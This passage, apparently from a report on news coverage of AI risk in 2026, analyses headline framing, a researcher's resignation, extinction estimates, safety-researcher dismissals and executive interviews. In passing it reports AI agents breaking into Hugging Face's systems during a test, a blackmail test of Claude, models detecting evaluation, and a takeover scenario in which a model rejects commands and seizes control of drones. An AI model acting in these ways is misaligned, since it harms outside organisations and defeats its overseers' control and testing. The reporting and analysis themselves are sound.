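| Sentence | Cause it suggests | Whom it invites readers to blame |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI agents went rogue during a test and hacked Hugging Face. | A change in the agents | The agents, and perhaps OpenAI for losing control |
| OpenAI resumed a hacking test two days after a security alert, and its agents broke into Hugging Face. | A decision to continue | The people who ran the test |
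| During an OpenAI test, AI agents accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission. | None | Nobody in particular |

The sentence about unauthorised access looks the most neutral, but it omits the alert, so a company's lawyers might like it best. The sentence about resuming the test is the hardest on OpenAI, even though it has agents that "broke into" a company, a phrase normally used of burglars. So a reporter can use human verbs and still hold a company responsible. The sentence about the test could still be unfair, because the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and readers might assume the alert warned of an attack on somebody else's.

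Naming the company as the actor is not enough. Navaroli referred to "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face", which a reader new to the story could easily take to mean that OpenAI did it on purpose. Readers also need to know what people at the company decided and what they knew at the time.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) separates two features that these sentences combine: whether people strongly associate the verb with human activity, as they do "crafting" but not "producing", and whether the sentence presents the AI as the one acting or as something that people use. By this standard, "AI agents accessed Hugging Face's systems" is only half neutral, because "accessed" is not strongly associated with human activity but the agents are still the ones acting. The researchers used the two features to edit descriptions of AI systems into human-sounding and plainer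 versions, which is close to what a copy editor does.

### Experiments on agent and tool wording

Experimenters have tested whether such wording changes whom people hold responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), more than 300 participants read about the making of an artwork. One version described the AI as a tool that a human artist used, and the other described it as an artist. Those who read about an AI artist gave the AI more responsibility for the work. They also rated it as more human-like (t = 2.75, p = 0.003), though the difference was fairly small, roughly 0.3 standard deviations if the two groups were about the same size.

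The two versions differed by much more than a verb, so changing one word in a headline would probably have a weaker effect. The experiment was also about credit for a picture, and people may judge blame for an injury or a break-in differently.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, studied a scenario closer to a lab incident. They built on earlier research showing that readers tend to see a nonhuman thing as a cause when it is the active subject of a sentence. Technology companies often write such sentences, as Google did when it said that its model Gemini "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". Participants read a short story in which "Dr. AI" gave patients dangerous health advice, with the AI presented either as an agent or as an instrument. They then judged how much responsibility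 the AI, its maker and the patients each bore, and the wording affected how much they assigned to the AI and its maker.

Neither experiment used news about a real AI incident, and both asked about responsibility rather than how dangerous AI is. Participants read one short text and had no other information about the company. Someone following the Hugging Face story in September would have read about the ignored alerts and the investigations as well as the word "rogue", and those facts could easily have affected their judgment of OpenAI more than the wording of a July headline.

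## Insider warnings and the coverage of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, news coverage shifted from the actions of AI agents, the main subject of the Hugging Face stories, to the beliefs of the people who build such agents. The shift began with a resignation. By the end of the week, the leaders of four competing companies had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down.

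### Five days in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

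He also gave an interview to The Wall Street Journal, and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished the story. Coxon said he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found its safety work earnest but concluded that no company could develop such powerful AI responsibly unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models act as their developers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, agreed and wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic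 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the week before, so the coverage of Coxon cannot explain it. The British politician Darren Jones did respond to the new warnings, citing Hubinger's comments the next day in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to a Sky News report republished by the radio station Gaydio. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the Trump administration saw slowing down as a threat in itself because it expected China to continue.

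On Saturday, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly endorsed the idea, according to The New York Times's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). President Trump told reporters on Sunday that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

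Both newspapers noted near the top that the essay came days after Coxon's resignation, which encourages readers to see it as a response. Amodei gave other reasons, including the speed of AI progress since the summer and the Hugging Face incident, which he thought nobody should dismiss as a one-off. He and Coxon had both signed a July petition asking the US government to help pace AI development.

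Headlines about rival executives agreeing can make a slowdown look like something for companies to arrange. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei also called for outside evaluators and some government cooperation, but these proposals were harder to fit into a headline.

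### Why this resignation became news

Other insiders had resigned over AI safety before Coxon, and someone more senior had raised the alarm two days earlier, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post calling for "extreme caution" and a coordinated slowdown. The Journal and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) both used Pachocki's warning and the July petition as background to the story of Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher. The petition had more than 1,100 signatures by the Inquirer's count.

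Amrith Ramkumar, who wrote the Journal's story, offered an explanation in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026): Coxon was quitting the industry after working at two of its top companies, and was making severe claims soon after AI systems had hacked several organisations. A resignation also gives a reporter one person's career and decision to explain, rather than a petition's list of names. Almost 40 years earlier, Kasperson and colleagues had identified resignations "in conscience" as a strong signal of danger.

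Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic, although some accounts simplified his sacrifice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been there for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, so Ramkumar's comment on PBS that he no longer had "skin in the game" was not quite right, though a warning that frightens investors would hardly benefit a shareholder in an AI company.

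Accounts differ on how long he had worked at Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) dated his move to July 2026, which would mean he had been there about two months. The Journal wrote only that he had moved "earlier this year", and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) said he had spent three years at the two companies combined. Axios' figure is probably the most reliable, since it came from an interview with Coxon. By any of these accounts, he had spent most of his AI career at OpenAI, but the TechSpot and PBS headlines identified him only with Anthropic.

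Axios also called him a "whistleblower" in its headline. The word usually means someone who reveals wrongdoing, but Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He mostly described people, including colleagues who used words such as "crunchtime" and "endgame" and executives who sounded calmer in the press than in private. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, a claim that outside evaluators could investigate.

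PBS reported that Coxon's post had more than 70 million views on 9 September, Axios reported over 115 million the same day, and Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million the day after. These figures count how often X displayed the post, so one person can account for several views, and they do not measure how many newspapers covered the resignation or how prominently. Still, many people probably saw the warning in Coxon's own words. Hardly anyone read the system card behind the blackmail headlines, so journalists had much more control over what the public knew about that test.

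### From "more than 10%" to the headline

Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, supplied the number. His post described it as a personal view and a minimum, and specified the period and outcome it referred to. Few headlines had room for all four details.

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the ten-year period. So did Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), though "believes" made clear that this was an opinion. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) included the period but dropped "more than". TechSpot included both in a subheading.

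The worst distortion was by Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, on a minor website. This headline combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and Coxon's deadline, although the article below it attributed the estimate correctly. The change of date matters. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance by September 2036 would be only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030:

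1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.04

Better-known outlets made similar mistakes. On PBS, the presenter Geoff Bennett appeared to attribute the "roughly 10 percent" to Coxon. Ramkumar had just presented Hubinger's personal estimate as a shared one, paraphrasing it as "we think there's a more than 10 percent chance". Hubinger had written "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" about the number.

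News coverage also changed Hubinger's remark about Anthropic's plans. He wrote that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted this accurately in The Next Web but then summarised it as the more definite "not on a path to finding one". TechSpot attributed a different claim to him, that Anthropic had no plan for what to do if AI started killing people.

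The BBC's report, which GDN Online republished, gave readers more context. Its first sentence included both the minimum and the period of Hubinger's estimate, and its second said that he considered the risk from existing models low. The report also noted that he had not explained how AI could wipe out humanity, but it did not compare his estimate with anyone else's.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared Hubinger's estimate with others'. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and Musk had gone as high as 20%. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. All three are well known for warning about AI, so their estimates show that Hubinger was not unusual among worried experts, but readers would also have needed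 estimates from less worried experts.

### What a personal probability means

A personal probability expresses how strongly someone believes something. If Hubinger had said exactly 10%, he would have meant that he considered extinction about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. He said "more than 10%", which is only a lower limit and would fit a belief of 11% or 60%. His post gave outsiders nothing to check comparable to plane crashes, which anyone can count, or a model of a nuclear reactor, whose assumptions specialists can inspect.

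Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people without technical training, including journalists, assume that a number from the head of alignment science is an expert estimate. But nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, we can check whether it rained on about ten of them. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will tell us very little about whether 10% or 1% was the better estimate of the risk of extinction, because both made survival the likely outcome.

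This is a good reason to distrust the precision of the number, but it does not mean the danger is small. A confident estimate of 0.1% would have no better track record. Numbers are also clearer than phrases such as "a serious risk", which one reader might take to mean 1% and another 50%.

Axios noted that inside an AI lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most people would hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety predicting a 10% chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The comparison is partly unfair, since Boeing would have much better data. But people who react with alarm have not necessarily misunderstood, because great uncertainty about whether a product will kill everyone is also a reason not to build it.

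A single number can hide what the risk depends on. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI was like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because developers and governments can change the danger. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that companies will keep racing, in which case she puts the risk of extinction at 30%. She thinks there is a 70% chance that they will slow down, in which case she puts it at 2%. Her overall estimate is:

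(0.3 × 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.02) = 0.104, or about 10%

A headline that gave only the total would omit her most useful belief, that slowing down would make extinction 15 times less likely. Adding a condition the speaker did not state can also mislead. Maxwell's summary gave the risk as 10% "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger stated no such condition in the sentence where he gave his estimate. If the figure applied only to a world without safeguards, the overall risk would presumably be lower.

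### Whether reporters tested the warnings

Much of the criticism targeted the people who issued the warnings. Gold agreed with another technologist, Bryan Cantrill, that spreading such fear was irresponsible. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport treated Hubinger's forecast as though it were a threat from his employer, Anthropic. Others suspected that the warnings were marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Critics of the press complained more narrowly that reporters gave an alarming number a huge audience without establishing whether it had any basis.

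Axios's editors conceded to readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that members of Congress and federal officials needed to know what the creators of AI believed. They added that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried in conversations over several months. Stanciuc similarly stressed that Hubinger was describing the state of work he was responsible for, so his post was neither a leak nor a quotation taken out of context.

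This defence works for one of the two claims in the story. Reporters had good evidence that many people building AI believe it could kill everyone, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names and over 1,000 of their peers had signed a petition. The evidence that AI actually could do so was much weaker, because three people who work at the same company and discuss the same worries are not independent sources.

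Some journalists did examine the second claim. Bennett asked whether the warnings described a theoretical chain of events, and Ramkumar said people at the companies worry about a model that improves itself, learns to reject commands, then gains control of machines such as drones. He also stressed how uncertain each step was. Axios' editors went further to reassure readers, writing that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat. That is hard to reconcile with Coxon's comment to the Journal that "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027.

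The same day's news included an allegation that reporters could check more easily. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The BBC mentioned the report only after the two posts and an expert's reaction to them, and Anthropic declined to comment. A company's handling of its latest model makes a less striking headline than an employee's forecast for the next ten years, but it is better evidence of whether the company acts responsibly.

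The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards also logged the resignation, under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

### OpenAI's dismissals in October

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Journal did not name the researchers at first, but later cited anonymous sources identifying them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI gave the only on-the-record account, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information", but did not say what the information was or who had received it. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all relied on the Journal's story, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), but someone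 who saw the news in all five outlets might have thought it well confirmed.

The researchers gave their account eight days later, in a public letter and posts on X. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides for the Associated Press. Korbak had heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the group OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI maintained that the researchers had broken clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

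Each headline favoured one side. "Alleged leak" follows OpenAI's account, while "dispute over AI risks" is closer to the researchers', since OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) gives a narrower description that both sides could probably accept. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a rule about information while doing safety work he reasonably considers part of his job. Outsiders cannot judge how serious any breach was without knowing what the three shared.

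The case matters to reporters because they need insiders for facts that companies do not publish. The September story about ignored security warnings at OpenAI, for example, relied on internal messages that the *Times* had seen. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If employees conclude that even talking to an evaluator their company invited could get them fired, they will probably be more reluctant to talk to a journalist. Reporters would then rely more on anonymous sources, whose motives readers cannot assess, and on people like Coxon, who can speak freely after leaving but no longer see what happens inside.

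## Executive interviews and the question of motive

An AI company may dismiss a researcher for talking to outsiders, but it employs people to arrange interviews with its chief executive. So reporters who lose their inside sources can usually still interview the chief executive, who knows a lot about the technology and has a strong interest in selling it. Some executives use these interviews to warn the public about AI as well as promote their products, and many critics think the warnings are also a form of promotion.

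### What an interview offers a newsroom

An interview, unlike a company report, requires a journalist, and journalists compete for the chance. The Information billed *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* as an exclusive, and its founder conducted the interview at the outlet's own event. CBS News' *Anthropic*, a trailer for a 2025 broadcast, advertised a visit to the company's "well-guarded" headquarters. Access can also mean seeing a text early, as when Axios received a 38-page essay by Amodei before publication and covered it in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A journalist who embarrasses an executive risks losing such access, although an executive who wants a large audience can't be very selective about journalists.

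Claims in an interview are also harder to check than those in a system card, where a reader can look up how the testers defined a term or how many times they ran a test. An executive can make a forecast in seconds that an economist would need weeks to assess, and the interviewer must decide at once whether to pursue it. Other outlets then repeat the most striking sentence, usually without the question that prompted it.

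Interviews have an advantage over documents because the journalist can ask about things the company would never have chosen to write about.

### Amodei on jobs, May 2025

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

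The article gives no calculation or study behind these numbers. Its evidence is mainly conversations with other chief executives and recent job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike. Of the three companies, Axios quoted only CrowdStrike as mentioning AI. Axios acknowledged that, according to Anthropic's own research, people were mostly using AI models to help them do their jobs. It expected that to change, and quoted Amodei as saying the change could take "as little as a couple of years or less".

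American unemployment was then a little over 4%, so reaching 20% would put roughly another 16% of the labour force out of work. For the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs to explain that whole increase, those jobs would have to make up about 32% of the labour force, and nobody who lost one could find other work. For unemployment to reach 10%, they would have to make up only about 12%. The upper figure therefore probably assumes large losses among other workers too, which the headline claim does not mention and a follow-up question could have raised.

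Amodei also proposed a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from their models, and Axios wrote that it could raise trillions of dollars. Each trillion would require about $33 trillion in revenue, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. That might be possible over many years if AI took over much of the economy, but readers needed to know that the proposal depended on that assumption.

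Axios raised the question of motive by pointing out that Amodei had spent the day on stage promoting his technology, a week after launching Claude 4. Amodei himself brought up critics who say "You're just hyping it up," and answered that sceptics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" This is a reason to prepare for a danger, but it does not help readers judge how likely the danger is.

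Other outlets quickly made the forecast sound firmer. SiliconANGLE's headline, *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025), replaced "could" with "set to", though the article's first sentence restored "could". Chris Morris (2025) wrote in Fortune that Amodei was warning readers that their fears about losing jobs to AI were "absolutely correct". Tom's Hardware's headline, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cause up to 20% unemployment*, kept only the top of the range, and the article said unemployment could rise "by" 10–20% rather than "to" that level. Read literally, "by 20%" would raise a 4% unemployment rate to only 4.8%.

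The most durable phrase seems to have come from Axios, whose headline called the prospect "a white-collar bloodbath". The article never quotes Amodei saying "bloodbath", but by July 2026, Fortune (2026) was referring to his "repeated warnings of an imminent white-collar bloodbath". He may have used the word elsewhere, though "went rogue" became associated with OpenAI in a similar way.

Fortune was reporting on an essay by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune called the essay a "rebuttal" of Amodei's warnings. That is too strong, since Amodei's forecast runs until 2030 and a lack of job losses in the first year does not refute it. But a forecast that covers several years is hard to disprove before they are over, which is another reason to ask for the reasoning when the forecast is made.

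### Amodei on 60 Minutes, November 2025

Six months later, Amodei repeated the jobs forecast to Anderson Cooper on the CBS programme 60 Minutes. CBS News' written version, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, quotes him explaining that without intervention it was "hard to imagine that there won't be some significant job impact". That claim is much easier to defend than the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and it does not support that figure.

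CBS presented criticisms that Amodei was an alarmist who exaggerated risks to help his business, and that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater". He replied that people could verify some of the company's claims now, while others would "depend on the future". An obvious follow-up would have been to ask which claims were which, because the blackmail test and the jobs forecast, for example, need very different kinds of evidence.

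The four people quoted by name in the written version all worked at Anthropic, while the critics appear only as "some in Silicon Valley". The programme stressed dangers, unlike most newspaper articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, but this emphasis did not make it more independent.

CBS explained the blackmail test better than most headlines had in May. It called the test extreme and "designed to leave Claude with few options", and reported Anthropic's statement that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when retested after changes. But shortly after telling readers that Claude has no thoughts or feelings, CBS also reported that researchers had seen activity inside the model that they "identified as panic". It did not explain how researchers could recognise panic in a system without feelings.

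Cooper's best question was about power. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Cooper asked Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei said that nobody had, and that he was uncomfortable with a few companies and people making these decisions. A company would be unlikely to include that exchange in a system card.

In Rogelberg's headline, Amodei warned that AI leaders like himself "should not be in charge of the technology's future". This goes further than discomfort, although he had also called for more regulation. Quartz used the same quotation and also told readers that Amodei had "cultivated a reputation for being alarmist".

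### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's interview

Koray Kavukcuoglu had more reason to reassure. He took over Google DeepMind in August 2026, the month in which the research firm SemiAnalysis declared Google's Gemini models finished as competitors. In October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost half a trillion dollars in market value in one day because investors doubted its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year. The Financial Times published an interview with him on 29 November, after four new Gemini models had restored the company's position.

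In *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), the Arabic version of that interview, Kavukcuoglu offered reassurances that Google would never entirely give up human oversight, that the departure of several veteran researchers had not disrupted its work, and that customers were moving quickly to the new models. He declined to give user numbers or market share. The article does not explain what that oversight would involve or who could stop a model that was improving itself.

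He also credited the recent leap in performance to "self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to develop AI. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) called this "a major factor". Weeks earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt's October story, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, added that Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

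| | October report | November interview |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on development | No significant end-to-end acceleration | A major factor in recent gains and faster releases |
| Role of people | Still involved in partly automated work | Google will keep human oversight |
| Other causes of progress | More computing power and organisational investment | Investments chosen six or seven months earlier |
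| Evidence on automation | Included the finding that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human help | No measurements |

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because automating one part of a job may hardly speed up the whole. Suppose coding takes 10% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it five times faster. Coding then takes 2% of the original time and the other work still takes 90%, so the team finishes only 8% sooner. A manager could truthfully describe AI's contribution to coding as enormous, while a colleague measuring the entire project found no significant speedup.

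The meaning of "self-improvement" also matters. In the stronger sense, each model speeds up the development of the next, so progress keeps accelerating. In the weaker sense, AI helps people build its successor, which is consistent with both of Google's findings. The four releases in five weeks are poor evidence for the stronger sense, because the models were variants of one generation, adjusted for speed or deeper research.

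Google's explanations still differ in emphasis. The company attributed Argon's score to more computing power and investment, but its chief then stressed self-improvement when he explained the wider run of models. Three of the four models came out after the report, so his explanation could partly reflect newer evidence, but he gave none. His direct quotations are closer to the report than the headline claim is. He said that no sudden change had made the company good overnight, and that choices made six or seven months earlier had gradually produced results.

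Each statement also suited its purpose. A company assessing the risk of losing control of its models has a reason to find that it has not passed a dangerous threshold, and a new chief facing nervous investors has a reason to show progress. These motives do not make either statement false, but a reporter who had both statements could have asked Kavukcuoglu how much faster his researchers were working and why the October report had found so little effect.

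News coverage made the contrast sharper. Someone who read only headlines would have learned in October that Google's AI was not building itself, and in November that it was at least helping to. The Arabic headline, which means "DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves", leaves out the people involved. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, was more careful and noted that Kavukcuoglu had not claimed that the process ran by itself. The News International usefully put the interview beside the report's figures on code, but left out the report's finding on acceleration.

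### How often the press quotes executives

The closest thing to a recent count is *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), from CARMA, a media-measurement firm that advises companies on their communications. It covers 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 major outlets in 45 markets. Chief executives made up 30% of the commentators and other senior executives another 25%, compared with 22% for regulators, 14% for academics and 3% for charities and think tanks.

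Among the ten most prominent AI and technology executives, Elon Musk received 30% of the coverage, Sam Altman 28%, Amodei 17% and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, 10%. If these shares are right, Amodei and Huang, the two executives best known for their disagreements about AI risk, together received less coverage than Musk.

The study's summary says chief executives were "almost half" of all commentators, but the detailed results give 30%. The study also covers AI in general, including business stories in which the head of a bank or retailer discusses productivity, so it cannot show how often executives are quoted in stories about AI risk. Measuring that would require a sample of articles about risk, with coders recording who was quoted and who was quoted first.

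Sanchis also found that coverage featuring chief executives was considerably more positive than coverage featuring any other group. Executives who warn of disaster are therefore probably unusual, even if they are memorable.

### The argument that warnings are marketing

According to one argument, executives exaggerate the danger of their products because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful, which attracts customers, investors or favourable rules. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a company's inflated account of its product's power. He was mainly concerned with outside critics, but Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applies the word to executives' criticism of themselves, which he calls "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism".

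Warnings about some dangers can plausibly make AI seem powerful. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) suggests in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that people may conclude that a technology able to end civilisation must be very powerful. The warning about jobs is an even better example, because an employer who hears that AI could replace half of his junior staff also learns that he might be able to cut his wage bill. But a model that blackmails an engineer or ignores its instructions sounds unreliable as well as clever, and businesses rarely want to buy software they cannot control.

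It is harder to show that warnings bring in money. CBS noted that Anthropic had gained customers despite its warnings, and that about 80% of its revenue came from some 300,000 businesses. Those customers may have bought Claude because it was good at coding. Sanchis found that Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, and attributed the rise to its disputes with the US government over export controls and military AI. Anthropic had already been warning about AI for years, so warnings alone had evidently not made it one of the most visible AI companies.

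Jones suspects that executives also hope for regulatory capture, meaning rules that raise costs for their rivals. Whether a rule would favor them depends on its design. A safety test costing $50 million a year would barely affect a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it could ruin a start-up. A tax on revenue would cost the largest companies most. A limit on how quickly the most capable models improve would also restrain the leading companies, though it could protect their lead.

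The weakest step in the argument is the inference that executives exaggerate because they have a reason to. A critic would need evidence that they say more in public than they believe, such as internal messages dismissing the dangers they describe to reporters. The available testimony suggests they say less. Axios reported that other AI executives had privately expressed the concern about jobs that Amodei was willing to state on the record, and Coxon had described executives as calmer in the press than in private. Neither account is independent proof, but both are evidence against the view that the fear is only for show.

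Ball is very critical of the warnings but thinks many of the people making them believe what they say. A marketing department could still benefit by choosing which sincere people to put on television. People who think AI will transform the world are also more likely to start AI companies, so belief and commercial interest can coincide without anybody lying.

### Where the argument fits the evidence

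Executives who warned about AI only to sell products would have little reason to ask for rules that might slow those products down. Amodei asked for regulation on 60 Minutes and again in June 2026, in ABC News' *Anthropic's CEO raises concerns over rapidly developing AI technology* (2026). Chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed a joint statement asking the US government to help pace AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced the statement in his newsletter.

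A sceptic can reply that executives risk little by asking for regulation when Congress is unlikely to pass any. That argument was stronger in 2025 than after the Hugging Face incident, when attorneys general and federal investigators were already pursuing OpenAI. Those investigations followed an attack, not an interview, so they do not directly show that warnings harm the companies whose executives give them. However, a lawyer could quote an executive's old warning as evidence that the company knew about a danger. Warnings do not seem to have earned much public trust either, since Sanchis found chief executives among the least trusted sources on AI.

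A bigger problem for the marketing argument is that warnings about AI predate today's chatbots. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* cites earlier warnings from Stephen Hawking and from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out seven years before Anthropic was founded. Bostrom was not selling a chatbot, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Marketing therefore cannot explain where the fear of AI came from, though it could help explain why the fear now gets so much attention. Ball's own argument is closer to the second point, since he thinks the industry exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

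Many executives also have a reason to play down danger. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, so a slowdown would probably hurt his business. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that Amodei complained of an "outrageous lie". In a 2024 essay that Axios quoted, Altman imagined a lamplighter amazed by today's prosperity. Sanchis lists a podcast in which Denis Machuel argued that the AI "jobpocalypse" was oversold. Machuel runs Adecco, a staffing company with an obvious interest in people keeping jobs.

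Amodei has had reasons to reassure too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described him as "changing the narrative" on jobs at an Anthropic event for financial firms, whose employees do much of the work he had said was at risk. The audience may have influenced what he said, but he might also have changed his mind after a year without mass unemployment.

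If critics attribute every warning and every reassurance to profit, no interview could prove them wrong, so their theory explains little about any particular one. A more specific version would predict that executives describe their technology as extremely powerful and their company as able to control it. Kavukcuoglu's combination of self-improving AI and human oversight fits that prediction well, as does Amodei's description of Anthropic on 60 Minutes as putting "bumpers or guardrails" on an experiment. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic was not clearly on track to align superintelligence is hard to reconcile with it, because customers and investors learn from the remark that the company may not be able to control what it is building.

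The marketing argument is therefore most convincing when an executive's warning is also a boast about capability, as with the jobs forecast, and much less convincing when an executive admits that nobody knows how to make a future system safe.

### Motive and truth

Proof that an executive warned of a danger for profit would not show that the danger was unreal. A fire extinguisher seller profits from fire warnings, but a warning from one is still worth checking. The executive's motive matters most when people cannot check the claim and must rely on the executive's word.

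Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real, and that an executive would warn about it 90% of the time if it were. If he would warn only 10% of the time when it was not real, his warning should raise her estimate to 50%:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

If warnings are good for business, he might issue one 60% of the time even when there was no danger. His warning should then raise her estimate only to about 14%:

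(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

An executive's commercial motive makes his warning much weaker evidence, but it gives someone who started with a 10% estimate of the risk no reason to go below that. The same applies to an executive's reassurance if he would offer it whether or not his product was safe.

Ball's complaint about interviewers is therefore more useful than speculation about anyone's sincerity. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause human extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hack, and Ball thought the next question should have been whether that was all he had. Hinton told BBC Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked Hinton what evidence would make him lower the number, and viewers could have judged his answer without knowing his motives.

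## Experiments on what AI risk news does to beliefs

Polling Newsnight viewers the day after Hinton's interview would not have shown whether it made them more worried about AI. They might well have been more worried than other people, but people who watch a late-evening news programme differ from those who don't in age, education and interest in politics, and some may have tuned in because AI already worried them. A pollster could adjust for age and education, but not for differences she hadn't asked about.

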